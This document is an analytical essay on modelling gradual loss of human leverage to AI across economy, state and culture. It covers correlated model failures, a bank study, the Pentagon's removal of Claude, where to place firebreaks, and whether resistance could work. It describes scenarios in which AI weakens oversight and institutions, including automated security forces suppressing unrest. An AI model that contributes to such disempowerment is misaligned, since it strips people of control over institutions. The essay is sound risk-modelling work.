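Models can also agree on a wrong answer because the question makes that answer tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in 703 pairs of models. On their scale, 0 means two models fail together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 means the maximum possible agreement. They measured how differently two models write by compressing their texts together, since texts with similar patterns compress better. The pairs that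 wrote most alike scored 0.167, and those that wrote most differently scored 0.086. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers barely affected the score. A buyer could therefore roughly halve the agreement beyond chance by choosing models that write differently, but a supplier's name or a quick comparison of answers would be a poor guide to which models those are.

Forecasts are more strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It cites earlier research for a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, who probably answered different questions. If *n* forecasts have equally large errors with correlation *c*, averaging them leaves *c* + (1 − *c*)/*n* of the error variance of a single forecast. Averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 leaves 85%,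 compared with 47% for three people with a correlation of 0.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not reduce the share below 77%.

Law is a useful test because governments might use several models to check a legal decision. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

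Given these findings, two agencies with different suppliers could make the same mistake because their models share a fault. A modeler looking for spread may then wrongly conclude that one agency influenced the other.

### A study of US banks

In *The Innovation Tax*, Kikuchi (2026) looks for spread in real data on 809 bank holding companies from 2018 to 2025 and concludes that AI is making US banks "algorithmically coupled". Kikuchi counts a bank as using AI in any quarter when its regulatory filing contains a term such as "ChatGPT" or "large language model".

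The study's network method models each bank's profitability using its own past profitability, its own AI use, and the profitability and AI use of other banks, with more weight on banks of similar size. The spillover estimate is the coefficient on other banks' AI use, which is 0.161 for return on assets, 0.679 for return on equity, and 3.13 for return on equity among large banks. The 0.679 estimate means that, before any feedback, a bank's return on equity would be 0.68 percentage points higher if all its peers used AI than if none did.

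This method can mistake a shared cause for spread. Suppose that in 2023 many large banks adopt AI, few small ones do, and higher interest rates raise profits at all large banks. No bank in this example affects another. The method removes influences that affect every bank equally, but the rate increase raises profits only at large banks. Their own AI use can't explain the gain, because large banks without AI gained too. The method would therefore attribute the gain to their peers' AI use or their peers' profits, and either would look like a network effect.

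Replacing size with the distance between headquarters gives similar estimates, 0.123 and 0.674. This similarity would be expected if both networks were picking up some other factor, but the distance-based estimates are too uncertain to show whether they are. Kikuchi acknowledges that the study has no data on which banks share AI suppliers, and so can't observe their common exposure. It also has no data on loans between banks, the usual route for contagion. Higher profits at similar banks are also weak evidence about how failures would spread.

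Kikuchi's numbers need checking. Kikuchi describes an estimation sample of 126 banks, which could give at most 4,032 observations over 32 quarters, but reports 24,270 observations for the regressions. The reported number is the same for large banks, small banks and all banks together.

A separate comparison of 10 banks that adopted AI with 36 that did not finds that adoption lowered return on equity by 4.28 percentage points. But the adopters were falling behind before they adopted AI, and their returns improved in the quarter they adopted it. The comparison also cannot measure spread, because it assumes that adoption at one bank does not affect the others.

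The method would be more useful with two better networks, one showing which institutions share a supplier and the other showing which depend on each other for money, information or enforcement. Separating spread from shared dependence would require data on institutions that share a supplier but have no other link, and on linked institutions with different suppliers.

### Timing, staggered adoption and outages

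The order of events can distinguish explanations that lead to the same final losses. In the first row of the earlier table, all three domains start losing leverage at once. In the third row, the state starts losing leverage only after the economy does. After a tenth of a unit of time, or about five months if a unit is four years, the state has lost about 0.01 in the first row and 0.0005 in the third. Records from the first months of adoption are therefore more useful than a precise measurement many years later.

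Comparing calendar dates can still be misleading. If companies adopt an AI system in 2027 and ministries adopt it in 2029, companies' losses of control will come first even if they have no effect on the ministries. Counting from each institution's adoption date is better. Losses that AI causes directly should follow an institution's own adoption, while losses that spread should follow adoption by the institutions on which it depends.

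Staggered adoption allows a modeler to examine both at once. The figures here are invented losses of leverage in points:

| | Its supports have not adopted AI | Its supports have adopted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Institution has not adopted AI | 1 | 3 |
| Institution has adopted AI | 6 | 9 |

The 1-point loss in the first cell is a general decline unrelated to adoption. Institutions without AI lose 2 more points if their supports have it, which is evidence of spread because they have no AI system of their own that could have caused the loss. Adopting AI directly causes a loss of 5 points. Together with the general decline, these two effects would add up to a loss of 8 in the last cell. The actual loss is 9, which suggests that institutions with AI are also less able to withstand losses elsewhere.

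This works only if the adoption dates have little to do with leverage. Institutions that are already losing experienced staff may adopt AI sooner, which would make AI look more harmful than it is. Dates set by the expiry of old software contracts would be better. A modeler should also check whether staff in the "no AI" group use chatbots unofficially, and what each supplier itself depends on. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that dependence can arise from chips, cloud services or the model itself, so two AI companies that rent the same data centers are not fully separate.

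An outage at one supplier gives a more precise date because every institution that uses the supplier loses the service at the same moment. Institutions that don't use it should be affected only if they depend on others that do. If a court's own software keeps working but its hearings stop two days later because the prosecutor's office can't produce files, the delay shows that the court depends on that office. However, like switching AI off for a day, an outage shows how much the work depends on AI but little about people's leverage.

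A supplier's update to its model may be more informative. If benefit offices in forty towns start rejecting more claims on the day their shared supplier releases an update, and offices with other suppliers do not, the shared model is the likely cause. If nearby offices with other suppliers follow weeks later, the change may have spread between offices.

### When a state removes a supplier

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon treated a supplier's influence over its own model as a security risk. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts, and Anthropic refused them in late February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that draws on the appeals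 court's opinion, reports that Hegseth then declared Claude a supply chain risk and that the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

The government told all federal agencies, not only the military, to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defense contractors from any business with the company, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The district court called the record behind these actions "slim" and ruled for Anthropic. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a national security risk, Bot Mutiny reports. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court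 had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely.

The department's reliance on Claude was a form of common exposure, because a supplier that can change or restrict its model can affect every office that uses it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a less visible form, in which a government buys a model and gets the developer's values with it, perhaps without noticing. Whether Anthropic's limits reduced human leverage depends on whose leverage the analysis tracks. The limits restricted officials who answer to an elected president, but they also let someone outside the department refuse to take part in surveillance of the public. A single score for human leverage across the state would hide this conflict.

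A forced withdrawal could also serve as an experiment, because the decision did not depend on how much leverage people had in each office. Researchers could compare offices that relied on Claude with offices that never used it, before and after the removal, and then check whether anything changed at other institutions that depended on those offices. The court rulings complicate the dates, and many offices would probably replace Claude with another company's model instead of returning the work to people. In that case, researchers would learn how one supplier's model differs from its rivals but would miss any loss of leverage that all the models cause.

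## Choosing where to place firebreaks

Once a modeler has estimated how much of a loss comes from spread, they can use the same equations to find which couplings are most worth cutting. For each coupling, they calculate how much cutting it would reduce the total loss, subtract the benefits people would give up, and check whether the cut would create a new problem elsewhere. The calculation takes minutes, but the lost benefits and side effects are much harder to estimate because most of the evidence comes from banking.

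### Cutting one coupling at a time

The table applies the procedure to the three-domain example with its invented couplings. The two columns of total losses use the linear model, one with an AI pressure of 0.1 on the economy alone and the other with 0.1 on every domain. The last column uses the version in which recovery needs leverage, and gives the pressure on the economy at which people lose all their leverage in every domain.

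| Coupling cut | Total loss, pressure on economy only | Total loss, pressure on all domains | Pressure that causes collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.678 | 0.111 |
| Economy to state | 0.151 | 0.498 | 0.213 |
| Economy to culture | 0.197 | 0.571 | 0.146 |
| State to economy | 0.214 | 0.508 | 0.200 |
| Culture to state | 0.235 | 0.553 | 0.142 |
| State to culture | 0.238 | 0.585 | 0.129 |
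| Culture to economy | 0.253 | 0.624 | 0.126 |

Cutting the link from the economy to the state is the best choice in every column, but the second-best choice varies. If AI affects only the economy, the second-best choice is cutting the link from the economy to culture, which stops losses near their source. If AI affects every domain, or if the aim is to prevent a collapse, it is cutting the link from the state back to the economy, because that link completes the strongest loop.

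Few laws would remove a coupling entirely. For a small reduction, total loss falls by roughly the reduction in the coupling, times the loss at the sending end, times the total loss that one unit of loss at the receiving end causes. Lowering the economy-to-state coupling from 0.5 to 0.4 should reduce total loss by about 0.1 × 0.130 × 2.19, or 0.028, compared with 0.027 in the full calculation.

The savings from separate cuts cannot be added together. Cutting the link from the state to the economy saves 0.053 by itself, but only 0.004 if the link from the economy to the state is already cut, because few losses then reach the state. A modeler should recalculate the whole table after each cut.

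When AI puts pressure on all three domains, even the best cut leaves a loss of 0.498, of which 0.3 is direct. Reducing the pressure on every domain by 27% would lower the loss to the same level without any cut.

### What a cut can cost

Cutting a link costs money and also takes away some of people's leverage. A ban on political spending by organizations, for example, would restrict unions along with companies. In the example where only the economy is under pressure, cutting the link from the economy to the state saves 0.116. But if the cut itself removed more than 0.065 of people's leverage over the state, that loss would spread to the other domains and cancel the whole saving.

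Cutting the link also does harm if the link carries compensation. With the coupling of −0.2 from the earlier example, the cut raises the total loss from 0.115 to 0.151. Suppose a government doesn't know whether the coupling is 0.5 or −0.2. If it cuts the link, the total loss is 0.151 either way. If it leaves the link in place, the loss is 0.267 when the coupling is 0.5 and 0.115 when it is −0.2. To minimize the expected loss, the government should cut the link if it thinks the chance that the coupling is 0.5 is above about 23%.

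Each arrow between domains combines several channels, so it may be possible to block only the harmful ones. For example, a coupling of 0.5 could be the sum of 0.7 from lobbying and lost taxes and −0.2 from angry voters. Blocking only the lobbying and tax channels would leave a coupling of −0.2 and a loss of 0.115, which is better than cutting every channel.

In *The systemic impact of edges in financial networks*, Alexandre, Silva and Rodrigues (2025) used data on a network of Brazilian banks and firms with 28,157 lending links. They removed the links one at a time and recalculated the damage from an initial shock with the recirculating version of DebtRank. Most links increased the damage, a few of them far more than the rest, but the share that made no difference grew with the size of the shock. A much smaller share reduced the damage, and this share was largest when firms initially lost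 about 45% of their capital.

A list of links to cut is valid only for the size of shock the modeler assumed. Alexandre and colleagues trained a program to predict, from the lender's and borrower's characteristics, whether a link would increase the damage under large shocks. Its predictions matched DebtRank's results for about 97% of the links not used in training, but no crisis has tested whether DebtRank's results for those links are correct.

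### How many links are safest

In other models, links can also share a burden, so having fewer positive couplings is not always better, even though the table may give that impression. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) represents the burden as grains of sand that fall on nodes at random. A node that reaches its capacity passes one grain to each neighbor, and the neighbors may then overflow too. The simulations used two networks of 2,000 nodes each and varied the share of nodes with a link to the other network.

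Raising the share of nodes with a link to the other network from 0.1% to about 7.5% reduced the chance of a cascade through more than half of a network by 70%, because the other network absorbed excess sand. Beyond 7.5%, the chance rose again because sand returned more easily across the links and each new link added capacity, which let more sand build up before a cascade. Every added link made small cascades more common, and the largest cascades across both networks combined grew. Networks with different capacities were also safest with different numbers of links. In one simulation, the weaker network was safest when about 5% of nodes had a link, and the stronger network when about 30% did.

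This model suits institutions that pass on cases needing human attention. An ombudsman with too many complaints can refer some to the courts. A few referrals help, but too many could stop both from working. The model suits lost leverage less well, because no fixed quantity moves to the next institution when a union branch closes, so the 7.5% figure doesn't carry over. Lorenz and Battiston (2007), in *Systemic risk in a network fragility model analyzed with probability density evolution*, also find the least risk at an intermediate number of links, but with a different mechanism, in which a weakening node tends to keep weakening.

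*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) shows that the safest pattern of lending between banks depends on the size of the shock. If the shock is smaller than the banks' total spare cash, and the banks owe one another enough for failures to spread, the safest network is one in which every bank borrows equally from all the others. The most fragile is a ring, in which each bank borrows from only one other. If the shock is larger, the fully connected network becomes as fragile as the ring, and every bank in it fails. Groups of banks with few ties between them then do better, because depositors and other outside creditors of the failing bank bear part of the loss.

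Suppose ten agencies each have three spare employees who can work without AI, and agree to lend them to one another. If one agency needs 25, the group can supply them from its 30. If it needs 40, all ten agencies run out. If the agencies instead formed two separate groups of five, each group would have 15 spare employees. A need for 40 would then exhaust only one group, but a need for 25 would exhaust it too.

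The linear three-domain model cannot represent this trade-off because it doesn't include spare capacity that can run out. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that when effects are linear, a ring is as stable as any other network in which all nodes have equal total links. A modeler studying whether institutions should help one another has to include how much help each can give.

*Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a survey, cites a result that having no links is best if large shocks are likely. AI could start as a small shock to a few offices and grow into a large one to all of them, which would change the best arrangement of links. This is a reason to use links that stay open in normal times and close in an emergency.

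Stock exchanges use firebreaks that take effect at set thresholds. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. The 7% rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020. The fall didn't reach 13% on any of those days, but nobody knows whether it would have without the pauses. China introduced similar halts on 4 January 2016, with limits of 5% and 7%. Three days later the market hit both limits and closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule. Because the limits were so close together, investors had reason to sell before a halt prevented them from doing so. Similarly, a government that promised to freeze automation once an agency had automated half its decisions could cause agencies to rush to automate before the freeze.

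### Finding the critical links with an incomplete map

Nobody has a full map of the links between institutions, so a modeler has to rank them from a sample. Niu, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing dependency networks explains how origins shape downstream vulnerability*, measured how much one can learn from a sample. They started from a few outcomes that a network supports and traced everything each one depended on. In a model of leverage, an outcome might be a tenant's ability to stop an unlawful eviction, which depends on a court, which depends on a budget, and so on.

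In 1,620 artificial networks with 100 origins each, tracing 7.24% of the outcomes was enough on average to find 90 of the origins, but a stable ranking of the links required tracing 87.7%. In a network of academic citations, tracing half of the outcomes produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking for the links already found. Including the missed links lowered the correlation to 0.29. A survey of institutions could therefore reveal early on what people's leverage ultimately rests on, but a government should be wary of an early list of the ten most important links to protect.

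How much a link matters also depends on whether anything can replace it. In a collection of 2,030 software packages, Niu and colleagues found that, under strict dependency, cutting one of the 9,496 links would disable 342 of the 1,416 packages they counted as outcomes. When they instead assumed that a node fails only after losing half its inputs, the average damage from a cut in their artificial networks fell to between 6% and 9% of the damage under strict dependency.

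Small changes in the share of inputs that must be lost to cause a failure can have huge effects on the predicted damage. In a model of the Rio Grande river system, the average damage was 97% of the strict value if losing exactly half the inputs caused a failure, and 0.09% if it took slightly more than half. This would be expected if most junctions have two inputs, because losing one means losing exactly half. An institution with two supports poses the same problem, so the most useful question to ask its staff is whether it could manage with one. If it could not, adding a substitute may protect people better than any firebreak.

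This study can help find critical supports, but its networks contain no loops, so it can't show how much damage would return to its source. In the three-domain example, loops cause much of the loss.

### Limiting corporate political money

Limits on political donations and lobbying address the coupling with the largest effect in the table. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes restricting corporate political speech, controlling flows of capital between domains, and giving cultural institutions their own governance. Sahoo does not test these measures, and in the United States the restrictions on corporate speech would face the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling in *Citizens United*, which protects independent political spending by companies and unions.

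Money is also only one channel through which the economy influences the state. If it accounts for a fifth of the economy's coupling to the state, removing it lowers that coupling from 0.5 to 0.4 and the total loss from 0.267 to 0.240. Companies could then use the same money to buy newspapers. If that raised the economy's coupling to culture from 0.3 to 0.4, the total loss would rise back to 0.264, undoing nearly all of the reform's benefit.

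British banks show that this kind of rerouting happens in practice. A 2013 law requires large banking groups to ring-fence their retail business, separating it from investment banking so that losses in one do not reach the other. *The ring-fencing bonus* (Erten, Neamţu and Thanassoulis, 2022) found that investors lend to ring-fenced groups at lower rates in short-term money markets and regard them as especially safe when markets are under stress. This is good evidence that lenders believe in the firebreak, but it doesn't show that the firebreak would hold in a crisis.

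The groups also expanded mortgage lending because retail deposits could no longer fund investment banking, according to *Side effects of separating retail and investment banking* (Chavaz and Elliott, 2020). A later draft by Chavaz and Elliott (2021) found that households could borrow more cheaply, but the banks moved away from providing credit lines to companies, and smaller banks took more risks to compete. Deposits' share of funding in the banks' global arms fell by 45 percentage points, and *The unintended consequences of ring-fencing* reports that the banks easily replaced them with wholesale funding. Central Banking's *Ring-fencing protects retail banks, but lowers total equity value* reports that another Bank of England paper concluded that the rule makes retail banks safer but lowers the total value of bank equity, and that riskier assets collect outside the fence.

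The side effect most relevant to limiting corporate power is that the mortgage market became more concentrated. A summary of *Side effects of separating retail and investment banking* says this casts doubt on the idea that separation reduces the largest banks' political clout. HM Treasury's *Ring Fencing Consultation* (2026) says the Chancellor still intends to uphold the separation while making "meaningful reform" to support growth.

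### Protecting budgets from emergencies

Crises can take money away from the offices that prevent problems or check the government. Sahoo proposes giving these offices constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority could change. In the paper's simulation, institutions reach the point of no return after 18 years if nothing is done. This takes 25 years if people have formal ways to contest AI decisions and spending rules give more weight to important problems, and 38 years with protected budgets.

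These delays depend on how much Sahoo assumed each remedy would slow the loss, because the published equations have no term for any remedy. If the point of no return is a quarter of the original capacity, annual losses of 7.4%, 5.4% and 3.6% produce delays of 18, 25 and 38 years. The benefit of protected budgets then amounts to an assumption that they halve the rate of loss. Sahoo also reports that capacity recovers when all the proposed remedies are in place, but the published equation doesn't allow capacity to grow. Judging by its title, one of the sources for the rate of loss is a paper on superintelligence and corporate capitalism.

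The idea may still be sound, because an auditor whose budget a minister can cut has less freedom to criticize the minister. But a supermajority rule also protects the office from ordinary voters, so it preserves the auditor's leverage over the minister by reducing voters' leverage over the auditor. And an office can spend a protected budget on AI systems as easily as on people, unless the law also protects the staff.

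### Buying from several AI suppliers

To reduce dependence on a single shared model, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that governments buy from several suppliers and require common standards, portable data and the ability to switch models without rebuilding their systems. They also suggest running different models on the same cases and examining the disagreements. In the three-domain example, these measures would reduce the pressure rather than a coupling. If they removed a third of the pressure on every domain, the total loss would fall from 0.678 to 0.452, a better result than any single cut.

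One third is probably optimistic, because different companies' models often make the same mistakes. Governments could also run open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, and one capable country could adapt a model for its neighbors. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues see three limits to this approach: the chips still come from a few companies, agencies tend to choose the supplier with the best support and guarantees, and somebody has to decide whose values the adapted model should follow.

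The larger objection is that supplier diversity protects the government's leverage over AI companies but not citizens' leverage over the government. A ministry that replaces its staff with models from five suppliers can switch between them, but it needs its former employees as little as it would with one supplier.

### Requiring people in decisions

Moon and Boudreaux suggest requiring a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes decisions, which addresses that need. On the five-member board with two AI members, a rule requiring at least two people in every winning coalition would stop one person from winning a vote with only the two AI systems' support. The number of minimal winning coalitions would fall from ten to seven.

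Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues would make the requirements depend on what the AI does. A court could use AI for internal research memos without special safeguards. If AI began to recommend bail decisions or sentences, the court would have to tell the people affected, keep full records, have a human sign each decision and allow appeals. More consequential uses would need an outside audit or permission in advance.

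In network terms, these rules make the institution strictly dependent on people. Engineers normally avoid such dependence because it creates a single point of failure, but these rules create one deliberately. If a court can't issue a sentence without a judge, judges can stop it by refusing to work, which gives them leverage. People are best protected when institutions strictly depend on them and their own leverage has several supports that can substitute for one another. A model that scores only how well institutions keep running would wrongly count every required human as a weakness.

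Requiring a signature does little good if the signer approves even dangerous requests, as most testers of Anthropic's coding agent did. Sahoo also warns that formal ways of contesting decisions can make delegation look legitimate even if challenges almost never succeed, so institutions may use them to justify delegating more. A rule requiring human participation should therefore be tested with planted errors to check that people can and do say no.

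It also helps if people have a channel that leads to action. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how Taiwan dealt in 2024 with fake advertisements imitating public figures. The government brought together 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. The resulting law made platforms liable for such advertisements, and their number fell by 94% within a year. This approach strengthened compensation instead of cutting a link. The case shows that the law worked against the advertisements, but the assembly succeeded because the legislature was still willing to listen.

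### Keeping the ability to work without AI

Some remedies help people recover leverage they have already lost. For example, if its staff can still do the work, an institution can take decisions back from an AI system that serves people badly.

In the linear model, this raises the recovery rate. If people in every domain reversed their losses 25% faster, the total loss under pressure on all domains would fall from 0.678 to 0.434, which is lower than the best cut achieves. If only the state recovered faster, the total would be 0.570. Faster recovery reduces direct losses and leaves less to pass on. Speeding up recovery helps even if the modeler has misjudged which coupling is strongest, which is important when the estimates are so poor.

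Paying and training people for work that machines do more cheaply is expensive. Competitors that don't do this will have an advantage, so each firm or agency has a reason to cut the expense first. Skilled staff also can't take work back from machines unless whoever controls the institution wants them to.

### When the state replaces lost wages

Redistribution is the most popular remedy for lost wages and the standard example of shifting a burden from one institution to another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays citizens an income, they can keep buying things and refusing bad jobs, but they depend more on the state.

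The three-domain model can represent both effects. Suppose the payments halve the direct pressure on the economy, from 0.1 to 0.05, but double the coupling from the state to the economy, from 0.3 to 0.6, because anyone who loses influence over the state could now lose their income too.

| Direct pressure on the state | Total loss without payments | Total loss with payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.267 | 0.177 |
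| 0.1 | 0.485 | 0.538 |

The payments reduce the total loss by a third if AI puts no direct pressure on the state, but they stop helping once that pressure passes about 0.063. If AI weakens people's leverage over the state as much as it originally weakened their leverage over the economy, the payments increase the total loss. A trial in one town would not reveal this, because the town's residents would be relying on a national government that still answered to everyone else.

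People should still receive an income, because poverty also reduces their leverage, but the payments should be protected from whoever controls the state. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the veto. Giving citizens shares in AI companies would make the income harder to stop, because a government would have to take away property instead of leaving an item out of the budget. Courts would still have to enforce ownership of the shares, so they should be protected too. A modeler would represent these protections as a smaller increase in the coupling from the state to the economy. If the payments raised that coupling only to 0.4, they would reduce the total loss in both rows of the table.

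## Testing whether the model fits a society

A ranking of firebreaks is of little use if the model behind it does not describe a society. There is no record of a society losing control to AI, so modelers must use weaker checks than grid engineers do. The most basic check is whether the model lets people react, because people's ability to react is the largest difference between a society and a power grid.

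### People who see a loss coming

People, unlike power stations, can notice a failure approaching and arrange alternatives, and they may form links that did not exist when the modeler mapped the network. In the early 1930s, far-right movements in Finland and Germany tried to take over the state. The Finnish movement failed, while the German one succeeded and went on to take over the unions and the press.

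Finland's Lapua movement began in 1929 as a campaign against communists and later kidnapped political opponents, including a former president. On 27 February 1932 armed supporters gathered at Mäntsälä, and the movement's leaders soon demanded a new government. Many of the rebels belonged to the Civil Guard, a volunteer militia. President Svinhufvud, a conservative who had come to power with the movement's support, gave a radio address on 2 March telling the guardsmen to go home, and most did. The government then banned the movement under one of the anti-communist laws the movement had demanded.

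In Germany, Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. A decree of 28 February suspended freedom of the press and of assembly, and on 23 March parliament let the cabinet make laws without it. The main trade union federation saw the danger and tried to adapt by distancing itself from the Social Democrats and urging its members to join the government's May Day celebrations. On 2 May, Nazi forces occupied its offices and arrested its leaders. By mid-July the Nazis were the only legal party, and a law in October put newspaper editors under state control.

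A statistical model might have distinguished between the two countries, since the Nazis had far more voters than the Lapua movement. But the Finnish revolt ended because one politician turned against his own supporters and the guardsmen obeyed him, and the model would probably have left out both decisions. The German unions also adapted, but in a way that made the takeover easier, so a modeler who adds adaptation has to ask whether it slows the spread or speeds it up.

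The Finnish revolt collapsed because it needed people, and they changed their minds and went home after a speech. An automated militia would not have done that, so the case is less reassuring for a society that relies on AI.

Adaptation can change the couplings while losses are still spreading. Suppose that in the three-domain example, unions, parties and courts begin to cooperate after the first losses, which lowers the coupling from the economy to the state from 0.5 to 0.2. If only the economy is under pressure, the total loss settles at 0.192. A modeler who estimated the couplings beforehand and kept them fixed would predict 0.267, which is 39% too high. To check for such a change, modelers can estimate the couplings separately from early and late data. If the two sets of estimates differ by more than chance would explain, a model with fixed couplings is wrong.

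### Whether the gradual scenarios leave out resistance

In a critique published in August 2026, Jedlička asks for more than balancing feedback, arguing that the outcome depends on how people interpret AI, whether they organize, which early decisions become hard to reverse, and how much institutions differ between countries. People whose income depends on AI might form a bloc to defend it, while those it has displaced might form another to fight it. People may also grow attached to AI companions, or rebel against systems that tell them what to do. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development.

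The critique is aimed mainly at the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes how manipulation, surveillance, unemployment and other harms from AI could accumulate until a society can no longer absorb a shock. In the scenario, set in 2040, a cyberattack on power grids on three continents starts the collapse.

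Jedlička's claim that both works use only reinforcing feedback is inaccurate. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance, crowds protest and riot, and the graph of rising risk includes temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and they discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and revolution.

The critique is right on the narrower point that resistance hardly ever succeeds in either work. In Kasirzadeh's work, resistance leads governments to increase surveillance, and the riots add to the disorder. In Kulveit and colleagues' work, an automated security force could predict unrest and stop it before it put pressure on anyone. These outcomes are possible, but neither work estimates how likely they are.

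Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's government controls companies more tightly. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their people's influence, the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least influence. This argument depends on how far countries that hold back would fall behind their competitors, which the paper does not measure.

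Jedlička's historical examples do not settle the matter either, because they are good evidence that people resist but not that resistance works. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Both groups organized quickly, but Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. Parliament, for which few of these workers could vote, made breaking stocking frames punishable by death in 1812.

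The critique is also hard to use as an alternative forecast. Jedlička allows for backlash that halts AI, failed revolutions that strengthen the existing order, and a long decline interrupted by a sudden revolt. No observation could contradict all of these. Jedlička presents the mechanisms as a way to widen the range of scenarios and leaves later work to specify when each one matters. Until somebody does, a modeler can use the critique as a list of missing variables but can't test it.

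### How much time people have to adapt

Adaptation only helps if it is fast enough. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on human and organizational change than on what AI can do. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor set out this idea earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which argues that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. If this is right, AI's pressure on each domain will rise slowly, and people will see many small losses before a large one.

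Kapoor and colleagues regard institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform, and they want society to become more resilient. They do not conclude that existing institutions will cope, and they criticize people who treat today's organizations and professions as fixed and work only to protect them.

The main reply is that competition may leave institutions too little time to adjust. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a company that keeps strict human oversight will lose ground to rivals that give it up. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that institutions eventually adjusted to the printing press and the internet, but think institutions may now have years instead of decades. Drawing on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, they add that when AI's profits go to a few firms, the political capacity to adjust may also shrink.

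Both views can be right about different institutions. A bottleneck is often a person whose approval an organization needs, which gives that person leverage. If competition removes that person, adoption speeds up and people lose influence at the same time, and a model that assumes a fixed pace of adoption won't capture this. But competition is uneven, since a software company can lose its customers within months, while a court or land registry has no rival.

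If competition matters as much as the reply claims, organizations with the most rivals should drop human approval first, and public monopolies should drop it last. If organizations change slowly for other reasons, such as habit or the time needed to train staff, companies with many rivals should be nearly as slow as courts. To test this, modelers would need to compare similar tasks, because a mistake in a court ruling usually matters more than one in an advertisement.

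### Models that agree about the past

Even a model that allows for adaptation can fit all the available data and still be wrong about what happens next. The table compares three models of a single domain with no couplings. They differ only in how fast people recover leverage after losing a share *l* of it. In the first, recovery is proportional to the loss (*l*/1.1). In the second, recovery also depends on how much leverage people still have (*l*(1 − *l*)), as in the earlier example with a tipping point. In the third, recovery grows faster than the loss because larger losses provoke stronger resistance (0.85*l* + 0.6*l*²). The numbers are invented, and each entry is the loss at which the domain settles.

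| AI pressure | Recovery proportional to loss | Recovery needs leverage | Resistance grows with loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.057 |
| 0.10 | 0.110 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| 0.20 | 0.220 | 0.276 | 0.205 |
| 0.26 | 0.286 | 1 (all leverage) | 0.259 |

If a society has only experienced pressures up to 0.10, the three models never differ by more than 0.004, which is far too small a difference for any existing measure of leverage to detect. Yet at a pressure of 0.26, one model predicts a complete collapse and the other two predict that people keep more than 70% of their leverage. The second model is close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe, and the third to what Jedlička expects. Because both would fit the past about equally well, a modeler could only choose between them based on a belief about resistance.

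More data on how much leverage people have lost would not help much while the pressure stays low. Measuring how quickly people recover from small setbacks, such as a court ruling they later overturn, would be more useful. If a unit of time is four years and the pressure is 0.05, people recover half of a small extra loss in about three years in all three models. When the pressure rises to 0.10, the recovery time doesn't change in the first model, but it is 3.6 years in the model where recovery needs leverage and 2.8 years in the model where resistance grows.

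So a modeler should look for a trend in recovery times. Increasingly long recoveries would be a warning of a tipping point, although they could also mean that courts had become busier. A difference of less than a year would be hard to detect without many comparable setbacks. Kasirzadeh lists such warning signals among open problems and proposes using historical data and controlled experiments to validate models of changing feedback.

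Until the data can distinguish between the models, anyone who publishes results from one should also publish results from its rivals. They should also report results for different networks, because the physicists' dispute over lattices showed that changing the pattern of links can turn an abrupt collapse into a gradual one.

### Forecasts that change what people do

Publishing the results creates another problem, because people can act on them. Suppose people would lose 40 points of leverage without a warning, and that each point in a published forecast leads them to organize and save 0.6 points. If a government publishes a forecast of 40, people save 24 points and lose only 16. The forecast then looks badly wrong, even though the model was right about what would happen without a warning.

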